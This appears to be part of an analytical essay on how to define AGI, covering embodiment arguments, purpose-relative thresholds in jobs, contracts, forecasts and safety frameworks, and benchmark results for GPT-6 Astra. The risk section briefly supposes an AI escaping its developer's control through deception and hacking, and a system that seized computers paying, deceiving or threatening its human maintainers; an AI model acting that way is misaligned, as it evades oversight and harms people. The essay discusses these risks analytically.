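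The team describe generality along four dimensions. *Breadth* is the range of physical conditions in which the system works. A long list of tasks is a poor measure of breadth, since many tasks rely on the same grasp. *Depth* is how well the system performs within that range. *Plasticity* is how efficiently it can learn something new when its existing skills fall short, and *continuity* is whether the benefit lasts. A new situation does not always test learning, because a robot may use a skill it already has to grasp an object with an unfamiliar texture.

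Human help is allowed, but demonstrations, corrections and manual adjustments all count towards the effort of adapting the system. To test Gordon's claim about harnesses this way, researchers could give the system a robot and record how many demonstrations, practice attempts and engineering hours it needed before it made an acceptable sandwich in an unfamiliar kitchen. Low numbers would suggest that the system already had most of the ability.

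### Brooks's robots and the argument from evolution

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for the formation claim in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Most AI programs at the time worked on symbols that stood for objects and relationships, and Brooks objected that people had already done the difficult part by choosing the symbols. In a standard puzzle, a program is given a description of boxes, bananas and which thing is above which, and works out how a monkey can reach the bananas. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks argued that an intelligent system has to extract what matters from its surroundings, and that what matters changes with the task.

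Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must connect to the physical world through sensors and motors. He did not count typed input and output as such a connection. He added that "the world is its own best model", because a robot can get complete, current information by looking again instead of relying on a stored description that becomes outdated.

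His robots combined simple behaviours in layers. Two of them, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer kept each car away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third made it follow moving things. The cars chased objects at a short distance, although no part of the program specified that as a goal.

The robots showed that behaviour can look purposeful with very little reasoning behind it, but they are much weaker evidence that reasoning requires a body. As *Physical AI* points out, they don't show that a system could plan far ahead, or think about absent things, without some internal record of the world. It is also unclear whether embodiment explains their success. Müller (2007) argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that they contained about as much representation as traditional programs, and differed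 from them in having no central controller. A program that never acts in the physical world could also be built without one.

Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, the first fish appeared around 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and react to a changing environment.

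The timeline may well show which abilities are hard to produce, as Moravec also thought, but it is weaker evidence about the order in which engineers must produce them. Evolution could only build reasoning by modifying animals, whereas an engineer can start with a library. Brooks considered a similar reply, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could skip straight to them. He answered that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, but that is not evidence about systems that prove theorems.

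### What acting might teach

More precise ideas about what a body contributes are usually called embodied cognition, and some are older than Brooks's robots. One is that perception is partly about possible action. A ledge may be a step for one body and a barrier for another, so a creature that sees the ledge also has to know what it can do. Another is that concepts get some of their meaning from experience. *Physical AI* gives the example of "heavy", which is associated with the effort of lifting something and adjusting one's grip.

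A third idea is that learners discover more by causing changes than by watching them. In a 1963 study, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around, and a mechanical link carried the other past the same scenery. The carried kittens were later worse at using sight to guide their paws, though they recovered once they could move freely. This may be because moving helps an animal learn which changes in its view come from its own steps. Similarly, someone who sees a lamp come on whenever a colleague enters the room may not know what turns it on until they try the switch.

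This is a good argument that a learner needs to intervene, but the intervention need not be physical. *Intelligence without Robots*, a published reply to Brooks, contends that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real environments. It proposes using software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to run. A program that changes a file, gets an error message and tries again is learning the effects of its own actions. Conner suggested that people care about embodiment because general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's environment, but a computer can also provide plenty of feedback.

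Tan and Jaiswal define embodiment broadly enough to include a virtual body in a virtual environment. Their claim about how a mind forms therefore allows one to develop entirely in a simulation, but they would still want to see it succeed in the real world before calling it an AGI.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that language leaves out too much to learn from. For example, "pork belly can be eaten" omits the conditions that the meat is cooked and clean and that the diner has no allergy or religious objection. When asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, a person ultimately relies on the fact that other people have eaten bananas of that colour without harm. Tan and Jaiswal take this to show that the explanation is rooted in embodiment. It is rooted in other people's physical experience, but someone who has never tasted a banana can learn from their reports, and a language model might do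 the same.

### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that begins with artificial animals, which pass if their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of their living counterparts. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and finally primates, using existing records of how these animals behave. At the time, Zador and colleagues thought no AI system was close to passing.

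They expected matching the perception and movement of animals to be most of the work of building general AI, and the step from there to human-level intelligence to be considerably smaller. They thought AI had skipped this work. Programs could beat anyone at chess, but no robot could effectively walk to the shelf, take down the set, lay out the pieces and play.

The test fits neither claim perfectly. It measures sensorimotor skill, which suits the coverage claim, but a simulated beaver can pass by building a simulated dam, without acting in the physical world. The test also offers a promising route to general intelligence, which gives the formation claim some support, but it doesn't show that this is the only route.

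Zador and colleagues also observe that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or acquire them quickly, because evolution has already done much of the learning. This somewhat weakens the case for giving each new mind its own body, because a newborn animal can benefit from its ancestors' physical experiences without having had them itself. Genes are one way to pass on the benefits of embodiment, and written records may be another.

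### Learning by watching

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and co-author of the embodied Turing test paper, makes a separate argument against relying on text that depends much less on bodies. He wants AI systems to have a world model, a part that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted differently. To act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation, a system has to compare the likely results of its options. People and animals learn how objects behave early in life, largely by observation, and LeCun thinks text leaves out most of this knowledge, so he proposes training systems on richer material such as video.

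LeCun's systems predict a simplified description of a scene, which should keep whatever matters for choosing an action. Predicting every detail of a video would be wasteful, since nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, a system generates several sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

If LeCun is right, a system trained only on text lacks something important, but it might acquire what it lacks by watching. Tan and Jaiswal count him among the skeptics of language models who put little weight on embodiment, and they found that his papers on world models barely mention it as a requirement for human-level AI. His argument supports a claim about perception, which is weaker than the formation claim and easier to satisfy.

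According to another extract at Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues set a lower bar, holding that a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed. A language model can do this by writing that a glass is more likely to slip if it is wet. A robot holding the glass also has to judge how hard to squeeze and detect within a fraction of a second that the glass has begun to move. *Physical AI* treats competence with meanings, accurate prediction and physical competence as related but distinct. Washing glasses requires all three, though the first may be enough to hold a conversation about them.

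### What text-trained models have shown

The success of language models counts against the formation claim. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such models still struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they lacked grounding in real-world experience. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full or nearly full marks for mathematics, literacy and general knowledge, including everyday physical facts. Brooks had expected such abilities to come easily once a system could move around and react, but language models acquired them without first learning to do either.

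The newest models also learn from images, and some practise in software environments, so they are no longer a test of whether text alone is enough. But they reached this level without bodies of their own. Learning from digital material even seems to help with physical skills. *Physical AI* reports that RT-2, a robot-control model, coped better with unfamiliar situations when researchers trained it on images and text as well as robot demonstrations.

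A defender of the formation claim has two replies left. One is that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models have embodied experience at second hand. That is true, and it may well explain why training on text works. But a defender who gives this reply concedes that a system can acquire a great deal of intelligence without a body, as long as it has the records of creatures that had one.

The other reply is that the models are still not *general*. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing long-term memories, and acting continuously in the world might teach a system to remember. The claim could therefore still be true, but its defenders need evidence that a body would supply the missing ability better than a change of software would. If they object only that the models cannot do physical tasks such as folding laundry, they have switched to the coverage claim.

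Tan and Jaiswal made a prediction in 2023 that is easier to check. They noted that few people claimed anyone had achieved AGI, and they expected most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until a system controlling a robot had succeeded in long, uncontrolled trials. Chen and three colleagues were convinced in 2026 without a robot, but the prediction was about most researchers, so it could still be right.

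None of this weakens the coverage claim. A language model could get full marks on every written test and still be unable to change a nappy, so someone who thinks a general system must have that ability would have no reason to reconsider. Better test results can't settle which abilities "general" should include, because that depends on what people want to use the threshold for.

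## The view that the threshold should follow its purpose: work, contracts, forecasts and risk

The threshold for AGI could depend on what people want to use it for, just as a fairground may set different minimum heights for different rides without any of them being the correct definition of "tall". People would first decide on the purpose, then count the tasks that matter for it. Someone estimating how many roofers will lose their jobs has to count roofing, while someone protecting a bank's computers can ignore it.

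*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes a similar idea by treating AGI as a relation between a system and several choices: a family of tasks, a weight for each task, a measure of performance, a budget of resources, the score that counts as success, and the tolerated share of failures, δ. In simplified form, a system qualifies if the tasks it does well enough carry at least 1 − δ of the total weight. Changing the weights or δ can change whether the same system qualifies.

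The choice of weights matters for uneven systems, which are the ones people currently argue about. A system that did every task well would qualify under any weights, so in that case "general" would describe the system and not its examiner's interests, as critics of weighting say it should.

### Work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which neither includes nor excludes physical work. The definition resembles Nilsson's 2005 criterion, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that it does not explicitly emphasise generality. Nilsson did emphasise it, arguing in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote for systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than special-purpose systems to automate those jobs. A large collection of specialised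 programs might satisfy the Charter's wording, but it would not be what Nilsson had in mind.

Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reproduces his sample of 22 jobs from an American job listing. By a rough count, eight are mainly physical, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer. Another eight, such as proofreader and paralegal, mainly involve working with information. The other six, including receptionist, security guard and tour guide, are hard to classify. A system with no physical skill might therefore do anywhere from 36% to 64% of the sample, so whether it could do "most" of these jobs depends on how much of the work in those six requires a body.

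Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He would reply by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". According to MIRI, he did relax the test by deciding that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, because many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had.

Official statistics give a similar picture for the whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into broad groups, and its estimates for May 2023 give roughly these shares:

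| Groups counted as physical | Share of US jobs | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, construction, repair, production, transport, cleaning and food service | About 35% | About 25% |
| The same groups plus health care, education, protective services and personal care | About 55% | About 45% |

These figures are crude, because the second row includes teachers who could work by video and both rows leave out the physical parts of other jobs, such as stacking shelves in a shop. But they show how much the result depends on how jobs are weighted. If only the first row is physical, a system that can do all the other jobs passes the Charter's test under either weighting. If the second row is physical too, a system that can do only the non-physical jobs fails when every job counts equally and passes when jobs are weighted by pay.

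*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI system passes if it performs a job and an employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The test covers fewer jobs than it first appears to, because the employer must not know that the worker is an AI. An AI working as a remote paralegal might go undetected for months, but a roofing robot would be recognized as a machine however well it did the job.

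People also leave out physical work when they paraphrase the Charter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had defined AGI as a system able to perform most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. The added word "cognitive" excludes jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

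Using money to measure what matters also creates difficulties. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a definition based on economically valuable work assumes that other work is less valuable. Such a definition counts a restaurant cook's work but not that of a parent cooking the same meal at home, although both need much the same abilities. The threshold can also move as prices change. If AI made proofreading almost free, proofreading would no longer be economically valuable in the usual sense, and the work that AI could not do would make up more of what people still paid for. A system's progress towards the threshold could therefore also push it further away. The Charter definition would work better if the list of jobs and their weights were fixed at some date.

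Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares families of AGI definitions by how well they would serve as public standards. He gives the economic family a middling mark on all five of his criteria, which include whether anyone can test the definition and whether it states its standard of comparison. He concludes that it is unclear whether current systems meet economic definitions unless there is evidence that AI is replacing labour across the economy. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same marks. Still, his conclusion seems right, because a system's exam score doesn't show that it could replace an employee.

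A single threshold is probably the wrong tool for planning retraining or unemployment insurance. A paralegal's job is no safer because AI still can't repair a roof. Separate estimates for each occupation would include physical work without letting slow progress there hide rapid change elsewhere.

### Contracts

For almost seven years, the definition of AGI also affected who could use and sell OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to July 2019, when OpenAI announced an investment by Microsoft and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by October 2025, and according to Fortune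 it was reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The Charter's wording would not have settled such a dispute. OpenAI could have argued that "most" valuable work did not include plumbing. Microsoft could have pointed out that its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as the point at which AI can match humans at *all* tasks (quoted in *Pathways to AGI*).

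The companies had apparently agreed on a criterion that was easier to measure, based partly on investor returns. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays the report, the agreement required systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, the systems need only have the *ability* to generate those profits, so deciding whether they qualified would still have required a forecast.

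The profit condition suited the contract's purpose because it protected investors from losing access before their investment had paid off. But it is an odd test of general intelligence. One narrow but popular product might earn $100 billion, while a system that could nurse, cook and prove theorems might earn little if a competitor gave away something similar. The condition also doesn't depend on which domains a system covers, since profit from software counts the same as profit from robots.

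New terms in October 2025 changed who would decide. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several arrangements still depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider offering direct programming access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
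- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves no longer depended on AGI. They ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI.

Aguilera Briones separates the questions of who writes a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. The panel took certification away from the company that stood to gain from a declaration, but two companies with billions of dollars at stake still controlled the definition. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, they said that the contractual definition had not changed, but not what it was. A weakness of fitting a threshold to its purpose is that the parties may have different purposes. Here, OpenAI had a reason to want an easy test, while Microsoft had a reason to want a hard one.

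Microsoft and OpenAI stopped relying on the test in April 2026. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced, Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it has been dropped. The companies have in effect replaced a judgement about intelligence with fixed dates, which suggests that an AGI threshold was never a good way to divide revenue. OpenAI's broader statement of principles, published the same month, also puts less emphasis on AGI than its Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

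### Forecasts

People who forecast AGI need a definition precise enough to check later whether the forecast came true. Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, has two long-running questions about AGI that differ in what they cover, among other things.

The question about "weakly general AI" is when a single system will pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. All four tasks involve processing information, although a video game normally keeps moving while the player thinks.

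The question about the "first general AI system" also has four tests. One is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which expert judges try to identify the machine. Two others cover programming problems and exam questions in many subjects. The fourth is a physical test in which the system, given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car or something equivalent.

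In late July 2026 the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The robotics requirement could explain most of this four-year gap or very little of it, and the medians alone are not enough to tell which. The second question also has a harder Turing test, which forecasters might expect to take longer than the car task. The first question has its own unusual requirements, including a limit on how many past exam papers the system may train on.

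A definition that leaves out physical work can still produce a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. When the Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, the median expert chose 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, chose 2047. Narrower coverage alone should make the date earlier, but the Institute's date is about 18 years later than that of the Metaculus question with the robot task, so other differences must outweigh this effect. The higher performance level is probably one of them, and the two groups of forecasters may also disagree about the pace of progress.

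An older survey shows how much wording alone can matter. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, but it was 2116 when they asked about automating every *occupation*. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) nevertheless say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction. Since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, physical ones included, neither the range of work covered nor deployment seems to explain the 69-year gap. Many respondents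 were probably reacting to how the questions described the future.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, which is several times the gap between the two Metaculus medians. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree about timelines. A shared definition would remove some confusion, but probably not most of the disagreement.

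The direction of change is clearer than the dates. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus forecasts for both kinds of question fell from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria included robotics. The forecasters apparently came to expect faster progress with robots as well as with text. For planning, Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for specific events, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. An official could prepare for either event without deciding whether to call the system an AGI.

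### Risk

AI developers' safety frameworks take a similar approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area it sets a "High" threshold for systems that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold for systems that could create new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds for separate dangerous abilities. Neither company waits for a finding of AGI before requiring stronger safeguards.

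Specific thresholds are useful for managing risk because a system can be dangerous in one area long before it is general. A program that can break into hospital computers is dangerous even if it can't remember yesterday's conversation. A specific threshold also helps a developer choose precautions, which the label "AGI" does not. If a model is good at finding security flaws, for example, the developer can restrict who uses it for that work and protect the model against theft.

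But separate thresholds can miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. A system that is moderately good at deception, planning and hacking might escape its developer's control even though none of these abilities looks alarming alone. Developers can test for such combinations directly, so the danger is a reason to add tests but not necessarily an AGI threshold.

Whether physical ability matters depends on the outcome that people fear:

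| Feared outcome | The AI system's part | Who or what would do the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them | Machines that are already connected |
| Mass persuasion | Writing and speaking to people | The people it persuades, if anyone has to act |
| Automated AI research | Designing, running and analysing experiments on computers | Existing data centres and the people who run them |
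| Biological attack | Designing the weapon or guiding someone through the steps | A person in a laboratory, or automated equipment |
| An economy that runs without people | Planning and controlling production | Robots in mines, factories and power stations |

The first three outcomes need no robots, but some of them could still cause physical damage. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by changing their speed. A model without a body could do more than produce information, because computers already control a lot of machinery.

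Automated AI research still depends partly on the physical world. A company can improve its software on chips it already owns, but new chips need factories, and data centres need electricity and repairs. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if AI did all the intellectual work. But it would not prevent the early stages, when developers may most need a warning.

Testing only an AI system's own physical ability can understate the risk of a biological attack. A system needs no physical skill to direct a person, as Claude did in the blogger's flat, but a risk assessor has to count what that person can then do. If the system's instructions let someone make a weapon that they could not have made alone, the harm is just as serious as if the system had done the lab work itself. The useful measurement is therefore how much better people do with the system's help than without it.

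Only the last outcome in the table requires a huge amount of physical work to be done without people. An AI system that had taken control of a country's computers would still depend on whoever maintained its power supply. It might pay, deceive or threaten those people, but it would need them until robots could mine, build and repair well enough to replace them. This dependence gives people some protection against the most extreme outcomes, but much less against a system that only steals money or shuts down a hospital.

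Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines AGI in a way that fits this larger concern. He means a combination of chips, algorithms and electricity, possibly with teleoperated robots (robots that the AI would control from a distance), that can do by itself what ambitious human adults can do. His examples include founding and running companies, doing research, and learning to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after very little practice.

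Byrnes's definition includes physical work without requiring the system to have a body. It is also much harder to satisfy than most definitions that cover only cognitive tasks, because it requires managing long projects and learning quickly. A company could train a separate model for each of a thousand factory jobs and still not meet the definition, even though those models together might do most of the physical work in an economy.

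Those thousand models would still matter to anyone worried about an economy without people. Human workers remain necessary because no available machine can do some of the work, and it makes little difference whether one flexible system or many narrow ones take that work over. The clearest warning might come from tracking how many people a power station or a chip factory still needs to keep running, which no test of a single model can measure.

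## How current systems do on cognitive tasks

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's payments to Microsoft apparently no longer depended on whether it had reached AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, still raised the subject. He closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) used as a headline. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He guessed that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

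OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is more guarded. It calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but uses the term "AGI" only in the names of tests. It never states that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, a claim that would require evidence about most economically valuable work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

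Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would refute a claim of AGI under the rule proposed by Morris and colleagues, but Walsh did not name any.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked what "generally smarter than humans" means, including which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to avoid a confident verdict either way.

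### Games without instructions

Brockman's best-known evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of two-dimensional puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't given instructions or told the goal. They have to try actions to learn what each one does, infer what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games are turn-based, so the patrols don't move while the player thinks, which makes this a strictly cognitive task.

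ARC-AGI-3 scores systems on how many actions they take to finish a level, as well as on whether they finish it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that needs far more actions than this loses marks, so a player who works out a lock after three tries scores higher than one who presses every button until the door opens. The score is meant to reflect how much experience a player needs to learn a game.

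Astra's score on ARC Prize's unpublished games depended heavily on the harness. The rows below show how much reasoning the testers told Astra to do, and the last two columns give each run's cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
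| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. The standard harness preserves only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record grows too long, the adapter condenses it (OpenAI calls this "compaction") so that Astra can keep using its earlier work.

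OpenAI had argued for both features before Astra's launch. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness of the time discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

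### Which score belongs to the system

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the scores comparable, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. With this harness, a model's only record of earlier play is the notes it wrote, and deciding what to write down is also a cognitive skill. Astra wrote unusually precise notes, using its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves, but it still scored far lower than it did with the adapter.

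But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives Astra something similar. Withholding this memory is an odd handicap if the aim is to compare Astra with people.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points more than at the maximum setting without the adapter. This shows that memory mattered more than the reasoning setting, but not that the adapter solved the puzzles. A chess player who forgot the position every few seconds would play much better with their memory restored, but would still need to know chess. Sol had much the same help in July and scored only 38.3%, though on different games.

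The adapter's score seems the better measure of the system OpenAI sells, because OpenAI says it uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. A harness built to win these particular games would deserve less credit. According to Franzen, Nvidia reported in August a score of 100% on all 183 public levels with an elaborate architecture of its own. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built separate tools for navigating the maze, fighting the guards and predicting the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so that run is a poor comparison with people.

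The standard harness is still fairer for comparing companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to the adapter. ARC Prize documents the adapter publicly and plans to report both kinds of score, but another company's model would need its own version of the same features. Many reports at launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for a single generation.

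Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that a draft of the announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results suggest that the draft used the score at the maximum setting and the published version used the score at the high one. Two Stanford researchers instead attributed this and other changed figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. Picking the best of six settings does flatter a model, but Astra's best score was only 3.2 percentage points above its worst, 96.7%.

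### What people score

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI used the official records of play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right, because people have finished every game but no single person had to finish them all. An average player loses points by failing some levels and using more actions than the baseline on others. Since the baseline is a median, up to half of the players who complete a level will exceed it.

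Each baseline sets a different performance level. If the standard is the average adult, Astra may already have passed it with the standard harness, scoring 62.7% against OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average adult. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's estimate is for the public games and Astra's score is for unpublished ones, and because OpenAI benefits from a low human score. If a system must solve everything people have shown they can solve, only the adapter's result is close.

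Astra also learned quickly by human standards. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now thinks leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

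ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it released the games that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. That is not true of running a shop or calming an angry customer. Read literally, "any skill" would also include physical skills, which puzzle games cannot test.

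### Mathematics, exams and office work

OpenAI's launch figures for other tests vary much more. For each test, the table compares Astra with the best model OpenAI listed from another company. OpenAI reported each model's highest score at any reasoning setting.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, 87.8% |
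| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer specialist questions in many subjects | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | Operate ordinary computer software | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business tasks across several applications | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% |

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation, and some could take a specialist weeks to solve. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so a model can get full marks without proving that its answer is correct. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some.

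Astra's work on prime numbers is better evidence that it can handle new problems. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this figure to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped lower it to 186, and has published the proof. A model can't have memorised a result that nobody had found, so this partly answers the worry that models succeed on olympiad problems because they have seen similar ones. But OpenAI's statement that Astra helped leaves open how much of the work people did.

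Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects, with short answers that are easy to mark. Its organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which makes a low score hard to interpret. Few individuals could match Astra's 57.2%, since each question was written for specialists. The score counts against calling Astra AGI only if AGI has to match a whole panel of experts. Astra scored lower than all three Claude models that OpenAI listed, which shows that the best model at mathematics isn't necessarily the best at everything.

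OSWorld 2.0 is closer to everyday work because the system has to use programs such as browsers and spreadsheets much as a person would. OpenAI reports the *partial* score, which awards credit for completing part of a task. If a system correctly enters seven of ten receipts in an expenses form, partial scoring might give it 70%, while full scoring would give it nothing. An employer would need to know more than Astra's average partial score of 72.6%, which could mean that it completed nearly three-quarters of the tasks and made no progress on the rest, or that it left something undone in every task.

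Astra scored 61.2 on a broader measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Live Science thinks the similar scores for Astra and Sol contradict OpenAI's results, but OpenAI's own table includes them. A model can make large gains on some tests and lose ground on others. Artificial Analysis found that Astra had got worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

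Newer models have already overtaken Astra on some of these tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives AutomationBench scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Two months earlier, Astra's 41.4% was the highest score in OpenAI's table. Gemini 4 Carbon still misses almost half of the available marks.

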